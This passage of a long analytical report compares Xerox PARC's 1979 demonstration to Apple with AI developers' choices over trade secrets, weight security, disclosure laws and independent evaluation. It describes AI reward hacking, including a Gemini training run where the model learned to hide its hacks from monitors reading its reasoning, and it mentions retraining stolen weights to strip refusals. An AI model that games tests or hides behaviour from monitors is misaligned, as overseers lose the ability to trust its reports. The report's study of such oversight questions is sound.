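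If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used what it allegedly took. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls this one of the hardest questions in such cases. Copying software can leave evidence, such as the Macintosh bugs that Windows supposedly reproduced, but a copied training method is harder to detect. Two laboratories that use the same mixture of data will still end up with different weights, and an outsider can't work out the mixture from either model. The best evidence would be in the competitor's internal records, but a company usually gets to see those only after its complaint survives a motion to dismiss, which xAI's never did.

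### Apple against OpenAI

In July 2026 Apple accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. The dispute is about hardware, because OpenAI is developing consumer devices that will compete with Apple's. But the companies are arguing about what employees may take from one job to the next, a question that also applies to AI research.

Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware company io Products, and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Tan spent 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Liu is an electrical engineer who joined OpenAI in January 2026. Apple's main allegations are that Liu kept a company device after he left and used it to download confidential hardware files, and that Tan told applicants from Apple to bring real Apple parts to their interviews (So, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI in California court over alleged trade secret theft*).

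Apple later alleged that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, which it called "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI denies the allegations. In August it asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that Apple had not shown that it owned "a protectable trade secret", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI also says that Apple is trying to stop people from leaving by treating ordinary job interviews as theft.

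At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to order OpenAI not to use Apple's information, but called Apple's proposal to inspect every device that held it a "huge ask" (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement the next day, so he never had to rule on the request. OpenAI and the other defendants promised not to use Apple's confidential information, to preserve evidence, and to let Apple's expert inspect copies of the devices and accounts that contained it. The agreement does not decide whether anyone took trade secrets (The Dispute Index, *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees*, 2026). The trial will not begin until July 2027 (AppleInsider, *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027*, 2026).

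OpenAI has since made a similar accusation against Apple. *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes counterclaims filed on 27 November, in which OpenAI says that an employee left Apple, spent six months at OpenAI, and took confidential information about OpenAI's devices back to Apple. OpenAI had earlier said that the employee sent more than a hundred files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple denies using the employee to get OpenAI's secrets and calls the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own case.

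Apple's claim about the interviews may be stronger than xAI's. Telling candidates to bring parts would be hard to explain as a way of judging their skill, whereas asking what they worked on is routine. Apple still has to prove the allegation.

Apple and OpenAI both say that about 400 people have moved from Apple to OpenAI. Apple's lawyer told the judge that only "a few" of them were "bad apples". If that is right, OpenAI has lawfully hired hundreds of people who know how Apple designs, tests and manufactures its products. These employees may be worth more to OpenAI than any of the disputed files, and Apple can't sue to get them back.

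### Investors who get to see the research

Large technology companies often invest in AI laboratories that compete with them, which is the closest present-day parallel to the deal between Xerox and Apple. The main difference is that Xerox showed its research to the company it invested in, while today's investors may get to see the laboratory's research in return for their investment, which is often partly in computing power.

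Microsoft has the most extensive publicly known rights of this kind. Under an agreement announced with OpenAI in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI and could use its models and products until 2032, including the models' weights and architecture (how a model arranges its calculations). Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's research, which the companies defined as the confidential methods used to develop its models. The research rights were to end in 2030, or earlier if a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's rights did not cover OpenAI's consumer hardware.

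Apple saw Smalltalk for an hour and a half and left without the code. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI gave it the finished model, a right to the methods behind it, and years to study both. Microsoft also owns the data centres needed to run the resulting models. The same agreement let it pursue AGI independently of OpenAI, so it could use what it learned to compete.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gave it some reason to avoid taking business from the company. If Microsoft won business that would have added $100 million to OpenAI's value, its stake would be worth about $27 million less than if OpenAI had won it. But Microsoft would keep the profits from that business, so it could still gain overall. In 1979 Xerox was the one that invested in Apple. Apple is not known to have owned any part of Xerox, so it had no such reason to avoid hurting it.

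Even a company with broad rights to a lab's research may not learn how it was done. The Information reported in March 2025 that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, had complained to OpenAI's leaders on a video call that they had not given Microsoft documentation explaining how o1 reasoned. Jobs had made a similar complaint at PARC when he felt that the researchers were holding back. Microsoft had a contract, but like Apple it depended on the other side's researchers to explain their work. Researchers who would rather not help can do only what an agreement strictly requires, as Tesler and his colleagues had hoped to do.

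### The Windsurf purchase

Microsoft's rights also seem to have made it harder for OpenAI to buy another company. In spring 2025, OpenAI agreed to pay about $3 billion for Windsurf, which made an AI tool for programmers. Microsoft sold a competing tool, GitHub Copilot. According to press reports, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology, which neither OpenAI nor Windsurf wanted.

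The purchase collapsed in July. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of its researchers, and paid about $2.4 billion in a deal that included a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology. Another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf a few days later. The companies did not publish their negotiations, so it is hard to say how much Microsoft's rights contributed to the failure. But the reported objection makes sense, because other companies may be less willing to share their technology with a company that gives one investor broad access to its own.

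Google's deal also gave it a licence to use Windsurf's technology and new employees who knew how it worked. Xerox gave Apple neither a licence nor employees in December 1979.

### What cloud companies learn

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had used its legal powers to obtain information from all five companies. Its staff found that such partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others didn't have. Some agreements provided for the partners to share intellectual property, staff, or information about performance and finances.

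The report described what the contracts allowed and the risks they might create, but did not accuse any of the companies of misusing a partner's information. Some of this exchange of information is hard to avoid, because a cloud company has to know roughly how many chips a laboratory needs, and when, to supply them. A large order placed months in advance is a fairly good sign that the laboratory is about to train a bigger model.

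Google is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its main competitors. Legal filings obtained by *The New York Times* in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could not own more than 15%. It had no voting rights, no board seats, and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Amazon had committed $8 billion by November 2024, also for a minority stake. The limits on Google keep it out of Anthropic's decisions, but its engineers may still learn about Anthropic's work while supplying the company with chips.

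The terms Amazon and Anthropic announced in 2024 were mostly about computing. Anthropic agreed to make Amazon its main computing provider for training models and to help develop Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon's cloud customers would get early access to a service for adapting new Claude models to their own data. The announcement did not mention giving Amazon the kind of right Microsoft has at OpenAI, either to Claude's weights or to Anthropic's research methods. Amazon probably still learns something from the chip work, since Anthropic has to explain which calculations it wants the chips to do faster.

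### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole information rather than paying for access under a contract, as some investors do. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

According to the US Justice Department, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. He copied material into a notes program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese company and then founded one of his own. Prosecutors said he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

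Ding's lawyers argued that the documents could hardly be secrets because thousands of Google employees could read them. But a company can let its own staff read its secrets and still take reasonable steps to protect them. The jury convicted Ding on every trade secret count. Xerox would have had trouble answering a similar argument about the Alto, which it had shown to thousands of outsiders.

The documents described Google's specialised AI chips, the software that lets thousands of them work together, and the network equipment that connects them. Someone with these documents would still have needed to design and manufacture comparable chips, then train a model on them. Ding's case shows that one employee can take know-how out of a laboratory, but it is weaker evidence of how much a competitor gains.

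*The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions about its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

### Why stolen weights are different

Someone who stole a model's weights could be using the model the same day, whereas Apple took more than three years after seeing Smalltalk to announce the Lisa.

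DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights. At roughly one byte each, they take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Someone with a copy can run the model on a single rented server with eight high-end AI chips, without DeepSeek's data, its researchers or the much larger number of chips that trained the model. DeepSeek gave R1's weights away, but stolen weights would work the same way.

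Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. Meta chose the recipients carefully, but any one of them could share a copy, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the internet for anyone to download. By the middle of March, a programmer named Georgi Gerganov had written software that could run the smallest version on a laptop.

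In January 2024, a model from the French AI company Mistral leaked in a similar way, appearing online under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Xerox could show Apple's engineers the Alto without giving them one to take home, but a developer that gives a customer its model's weights has no comparable way to limit what the customer can do with them.

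Anyone with a copy of the model can also keep training it, including to stop it refusing dangerous requests. The original developer can't see what they ask the model or cut off their access. A rival laboratory that steals the model can distil it into a smaller one as easily as the developer could.

A rival that steals a model's weights does not learn from them how to build the next model, and its copy will soon be out of date. If the rival would have matched the model within six months anyway, the theft saves it at most six months. The gain could be much larger if the model is unreleased and has an unusual ability, or if the attacker could never have built one.

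### How secure are the weights?

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. It set out five levels of security, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. Its examples of attackers' resources are rough, but they show how quickly the threat grows from one level to the next.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Example of the attacker's resources |
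|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten skilled people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | A hundred skilled people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand skilled people, several years, up to $1 billion |

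RAND's researchers thought in 2024 that no developer could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would take years and government help. Their more immediate recommendations included keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people use them directly, and preparing for dishonest employees.

Some of these measures rely on the large size of the weight files. If a developer let no more than five gigabytes a day leave the computers that store a 700-gigabyte model, copying the whole model would take 140 days, which would give the security team a good chance of noticing. The limit would still leave plenty of room for text, since a gigabyte holds hundreds of millions of words. But it would not stop someone like Ding from taking the know-how behind the weights, because 2,000 pages of documents take up far less than a gigabyte.

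Anthropic adopted a limit of this kind in May 2025, along with a rule that more than one person must approve certain access to the weights. The company said its new standard, ASL-3, included more than 100 security measures and should protect Claude Opus 4 from most attackers, but it did not claim to stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that Anthropic had narrowed the standard shortly before it took effect, so that it no longer required the company to stop theft by employees who already had access to systems that handle the weights.

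Anthropic was open about the gap, but it is an awkward one. Ding was an employee with legitimate access to what he took, and an attacker who wants a model's weights may find it easier to recruit someone like him than to break in from outside. A state can also put pressure on an employee's family.

Google DeepMind has linked its plans to RAND's security levels, recommending stronger protection for models that could greatly speed up AI research. That is sensible, because a rival that stole such a model could use it to build the next one. Stolen weights normally don't include the know-how needed to develop a new model, but a model this capable would supply some of it.

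A developer that gives only a few people access to its best model will be harder to steal from, but its own researchers will probably learn more slowly, because they need to run experiments on the weights to improve the model. PARC's staff, by contrast, shared code freely, as they did with Ingalls's graphics software.

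## What must AI developers disclose, and what do they hold back?

No law in 1979 required Xerox to tell anyone what PARC's computers could do. It opened the laboratory to Apple because it wanted Apple's shares. Frontier AI developers have less choice in December 2026. California and the European Union require them to describe the dangers of their models, and New York will do so from January. Securities law also requires them to tell investors about anything likely to affect the value of their shares. But only officials receive the most sensitive details, and a rival that reads everything public will still learn little about how to train a model.

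### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists its four main duties. All frontier developers must post a report before they make a new frontier model available to others, and must report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A catastrophe here means, roughly, an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

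According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers may redact parts of the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the public can't get incident reports through records requests. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, explains that officials may share these reports with lawmakers and other agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets.

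SB 53 requires the least public disclosure about unreleased models. A developer has to publish a report only before releasing a model, so it doesn't have to write one for a model that only its own staff use. It does have to send the state a summary of any catastrophic risk from using the model internally, but that summary isn't public. If the developer demonstrated the model to a competitor, as PARC demonstrated Smalltalk, it probably still wouldn't have to publish anything, because the visitors would only be watching the model being used.

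Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments gave it California's revenue threshold and cut the fines to a tenth of those in the original bill, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The act also allows redactions similar to those in California's law. The main differences between the two laws are New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its new office, within the state's financial regulator, that can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

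Both state laws could face federal challenges. President Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, which would take Congress or a court.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose more, but mostly to regulators. A developer must publish a summary of the data it used to train a general-purpose model, including the websites it drew on most heavily. Rivals can learn from this summary where the data came from, but not how the developer filtered or mixed it. Developers must give technical documentation, which covers the training process, to the EU's AI Office if it asks, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

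A code of practice published in July 2025 details what the EU's AI Act requires of companies that develop the most capable models. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories send the AI Office a full report on each model's risks. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce those risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

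| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | Summary of training data; sometimes summaries of the safety documents |
| Officials only | Risks from internal use; incident reports | Incident reports | Technical documentation; full risk reports; incident reports |
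| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025, and fines became possible in August 2026 |

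Under the European code, a developer must report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days. California's law counts such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a rival or a foreign government stole a model and used it quietly, without causing either, the developer would not have to report the theft under that law.

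### What investors learn

Companies also disclose information to raise money. Anyone at Xerox could read Apple's 1980 prospectus. According to the news site Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

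Those figures are striking, but they don't give a competitor a method. A rival could conclude that it should use AI more heavily in its own engineering, which every large laboratory was already doing. The figures are also a poor measure of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If both numbers are right, Anthropic was producing 45 times as much code while its models were improving only about twice as fast.

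Investors read a company's filings to judge whether it will make money. A filing is fairly reliable on the points it covers, because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits. But the company can describe its dangers in general terms, as Apple described its competitors, without giving the evidence an outside scientist would want.

### Showing the evidence to a few people

A developer can also let a small group of outsiders see what it won't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious users, and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had therefore begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access", and METR would publish its conclusions. Anthropic and other companies had also promised to work with outside auditors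 or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Showing unreleased work to METR is much safer than showing it to Apple was for Xerox. METR does not sell AI models, and Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But an evaluator may see confidential work from several rivals at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's staff can move to other jobs with what they have learned, and attackers can try to steal information from its computers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and tried to reach internal data in May. It believes they got nothing sensitive.

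The terms of access determine how much the public learns. The public can read a redacted version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), while METR read a fuller one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to do catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

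Anthropic could have blocked that review or removed any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication. Readers still had to rely on METR's judgement of examples they could not see.

The problem grew two weeks later, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Under the new terms, METR could at least disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It could also freely share its main conclusions about risk.

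One difference between the public and private versions of the August report is known only because an outsider read both. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It considered a figure above two plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it sounded more definite than Anthropic was.

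In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Two weeks with the cryptographers

Anthropic first showed its work on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers, to a different small group. An internal model had found a new way to attack some of these codes. If the attack worked in practice, publishing it without warning could have endangered systems that banks and governments were adopting. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic shared the results with several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers. Those members had two weeks to review the results before 30 November, when Anthropic released them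 and the panel published its verdict.

They used the time to work out how much computation the attack would need. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack matters mainly for larger versions of the codes, because the computation it needs grows much more slowly with size than experts had expected. At the sizes now in use, it needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. Even 2 to the power 1,000 quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits, would be far too few. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to the new codes.

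Anthropic had done something similar in July, when Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. The company told HAWK's developers and gave advance copies to government and industry partners, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026).

The November secret was not completely kept. On 26 November, *Nature* published an article speculating about a devastating breakthrough, and the panel's new website, which promised a statement, made people more nervous. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, complains that people took the existence of a careful disclosure plan as evidence of catastrophe, and thinks everyone should have waited.

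Rumours like these can also help competitors. A rival that heard Anthropic had broken something important would have known that such a break was possible, and might have guessed where to look from the names of the experts on the panel. But a much longer delay would also have been risky. The panel mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that built on OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so other people were already working on similar codes and might have found the same weakness without telling anyone.

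### Why a safety finding is different

Xerox could lose customers if Apple used PARC's ideas well, but a laboratory usually benefits when competitors use its safety findings. If one laboratory discovers that a training mistake makes models deceptive and its competitors avoid the mistake, everyone who uses the competitors' models is safer, including the first laboratory's own staff.

Google gave a good example when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. It examined a training run that had accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, to see what effect this had. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as by altering a test so that a broken program passes. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Argon.

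Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

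Dragan and Popa (2026) used the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI had given a similar reason for leaving o1's reasoning alone two years earlier. Google's figures make it possible for a competitor to act on that argument. Google gave up very little by disclosing them, because they do not help anyone build a more capable model.

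Sharing failed experiments can be useful for the same reason, though laboratories keep secret the ones that would save a rival money. When Anthropic reported that it had found no better attack on codes built from unstructured lattices, the cryptographers treated this as meaningful evidence that those codes are secure. The cryptographers asked AI laboratories to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they made.

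### Findings that serve both purposes

Many findings are hard to sort into safety research to disclose and commercial research to hold back, because a safety method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it easier to sell. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, described a way to train AI systems on people's choices between two examples of behaviour. They were partly looking for a safer way to tell a system what people want. OpenAI later used the same approach to turn a language model into ChatGPT, and its competitors adopted it too.

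The evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment is a harder case. The public has good reason to want to know whether AI is speeding up the development of more powerful AI, since that could leave everyone less time to prepare. But the best evidence probably includes which parts of the research Claude does well and how engineers use it, which a rival could copy. Publishing only the overall estimate reveals much less. However, METR found that the evidence behind the estimate had several plausible interpretations, and outside scientists can't judge between them without seeing it.

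Publishing details of a developer's monitoring could help competitors watch their own models more closely, but it could also help hostile users avoid being caught. Once the developer has fixed the gaps in its monitoring, it can often disclose what kinds of behaviour it had missed, though the fixes may take months.

### What competitors may tell one another

Rival laboratories could exchange safety findings privately, but competition law makes them cautious. American law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar rule. Competitors who share their prices, costs or release plans risk breaking these laws, because each can then adjust its behaviour to the other's. Sharing technical warnings carries much less legal risk. In 2014 the two US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to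 raise concerns, because such information differs from the kind companies use to fix prices.

By that reasoning, Google could safely tell OpenAI that penalising a model's written reasoning had taught it to hide its hacks. It would be far riskier for the two companies to agree not to release new models until spring, even if both believed they needed the time for safety tests, because competition law is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back products. The authorities' 2014 statement did not specifically cover AI safety, and in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less guidance.

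In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that all its member companies had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for unsafe behaviour and published what they found. But in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that private exchanges are so difficult socially and legally that laboratories learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish. Cotra adds that researchers at AI companies read competitors' safety reports for practical ideas but usually find too little detail to copy the methods.

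### The argument over secrecy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares advanced AI to other technologies that could cause mass casualties, and argues that governments and companies should keep the weights of the most capable models away from terrorists and other hostile groups. When Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, it said that a copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox, built from published security fixes, suggest that even a small disclosure can help an attacker who has a capable model.

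Another argument for secrecy is that a lead gives a developer time to test its models. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and wants to spend three of them testing its next model. If its methods leak and the lead shrinks to two months, it has to cut the tests short or fall behind. But this helps safety only if the developer would use its lead for testing, and it could instead use the time to build something more powerful. No law requires OpenAI or Anthropic to give up speed for safety, but Cotra reports that both said in 2026 that they had slowed some training to improve it.

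Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). If a company developed extremely capable AI in secret, only a few insiders could look for signs of danger, and many of the people best able to help would not know there was a problem. Those insiders would also gain power over everyone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI might use it to seize control of a country. They recommended that developers disclose what their models can do and give several independent groups access to the same abilities.

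Anthropic answers that evaluators can see the evidence on the public's behalf. Cotra replies that outsiders must then trust the evaluators' judgement as well as their honesty, even though nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that scientists can disagree with them and the public can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. She accepts some limits. When METR investigated an OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

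The two sides are often talking about different information. Hendrycks and his colleagues were mainly worried about weights, while Cotra wants evidence about risk, and a company can protect its weights and still publish much of that evidence. Secrecy and disclosure conflict over capabilities, because a developer cannot warn the public that a model can do something dangerous without telling its rivals that it is possible. That knowledge helps rivals, as o1 showed, but the benefit shrinks quickly when several laboratories are only months apart, and the public may have no other way to learn of the danger.

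## How should an AI developer decide whether to show unreleased work?

Disclosure laws let AI developers decide whether to demonstrate an unreleased model to an investor, a customer or a rival. Xerox faced a similar decision in 1979 and handled it badly. Its mistakes suggest steps to take before, during and after a visit, and a way to estimate roughly whether the visit is worthwhile.

### Before the visit

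A developer should start by listing what the visitors already know, because a demonstration can harm the developer only through what it adds to that knowledge. PARC's first demonstration to Apple added little. Living Computers quotes Goldberg describing it as a "here's-a-word-processor-there's-a-drawing-tool demo", and thousands of other visitors had seen much the same. The fuller demonstration added a close look at Smalltalk and answers to Atkinson's questions. An AI developer can compile this list from published papers, competitors' released models and the visitors' past work.

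The developer should then decide separately whether to share the result, the method and the working artefact. The result is the knowledge that something can be done, such as a model's score on a hard test. The method is how the developer did it. For an AI model, the artefact is the weights or an account that lets the visitor question the model freely. PARC did not keep these separate. When Ingalls changed the scrolling in front of Jobs, he showed both a result and some of the method. An AI developer can separate them more easily than PARC could, by running the model on its own computers on a few problems the visitor brings and handing over only the answers.

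The people who built the work should say what a skilled viewer could infer from it. Xerox signed its deal without asking PARC's researchers, but they also misjudged the risk because they expected Smalltalk's slowness to put Apple off. A better check would be to rehearse the demonstration for an engineer from another team, who then writes down what they would try to build.

Harmless-looking details can reveal a lot about an AI model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a tester who sees the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word may be able to work out its size and part of its design.

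### Who decides, and on what terms

One named person should make the decision before the visitors arrive. PARC refused to give the demonstration, and Xerox headquarters overruled it by telephone. Goldberg recalled warning Xerox's executives that they were about to "give away the kitchen sink", according to Mac History's *Did Steve Jobs steal everything from Xerox PARC?* She said she would give the demonstration only under orders, because then the executives would be responsible. The order settled who was responsible, but only after Jobs had started making demands. The person who decides should not be the one negotiating the deal, because the negotiator will get credit for the investment and probably none of the blame if the company loses its lead.

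Before seeing unreleased work, a visitor should agree in writing on how it may use what it sees. Xerox apparently got no such promise from Apple and tried to make up for this ten years later. In December 1989 its chairman, David Kearns, told the Los Angeles Times that Xerox had proposed a licence to Apple the week before and that Apple had rebuffed it. By then Apple had been selling Macintoshes for almost six years and had little reason to agree, far less than in the summer of 1979, when it still wanted to get into PARC.

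The terms should also cover contact between the two companies' staff. Tesler told the Computer History Museum that during the demonstration or just after it, he began to think about working at Apple. A former girlfriend at Apple later offered to introduce him to the right manager. No contract could have stopped him from having the idea, and competitors that agree not to hire each other's staff risk breaking competition law. A developer can still choose who meets the visitors and require later requests to go to the person who approved the visit. Apple's requests for mice and fonts went to Roy Lahr, one of the partnership's keenest supporters at Xerox.

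PARC was right to have an ordinary demonstration and a confidential one, but Apple got the confidential one by complaining. Xerox had bought its Apple shares four months earlier, so it gained little from the second demonstration beyond goodwill in any remaining negotiations. A developer that shows its work in stages should promise only the first stage and ask for something new in return for each later one.

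Finally, the developer should write down what it expects to gain and check later whether it did. Tesler thought Xerox headquarters hoped that Apple would manufacture PARC's computers, which never happened. Xerox's Apple shares did extremely well, but mostly because investors became enthusiastic about Apple. A company that looks only at its total gain could conclude that its policy on visitors was good when its investment was lucky.

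### A test in numbers

The developer should show the work only if

B > p × m × V + H

B is the return the developer expects from the showing, p is the chance that the viewer uses what it sees, m is the number of months of lead the developer would then lose, and V is the value to the developer of a month's lead. H is the expected harm to everyone else, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by how much the showing raises its probability. Most of these figures will be guesses, but writing them down helps the developer find out which guess decides the answer.

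For Xerox, B was about $16.55 million, the paper gain on its Apple shares at the offer price. Apple used what it saw, so p is 1 in hindsight, and m was at most 20 months. H was roughly zero, since the public gained from better computers. The deal therefore paid off if each month of lead was worth less than about $830,000 to Xerox.

It was probably worth less. Danish guessed that Xerox had sold at most 10,000 Stars by 1984. At $16,500 each, that would be $165 million over about three years, or $4.6 million a month. If a tenth of that was profit, losing all the profit for 20 months would have cost Xerox $9.2 million, well below the gain on the shares. This estimate overstates the damage because Apple's head start did not take away every Star customer, but it also leaves out Xerox's chance of winning the much larger market for cheap computers. That chance was small, but anyone who thinks it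 was substantial would need a higher V.

Xerox's executives could not have known in 1979 how well the shares would do. Suppose they expected to triple their money, a gain of $2.1 million, and thought Apple was equally likely to use PARC's work or ignore it. With the same m and V, the expected loss is 0.5 × 20 × $460,000, or $4.6 million, so they should have refused. But if Apple's engineers already knew so much that the visit would save them only eight months, the expected loss falls to about $1.8 million, and Xerox should have accepted. The decision therefore depended heavily on what Apple already knew, and there is no sign that anyone at headquarters tried to find out.

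### An invented AI case

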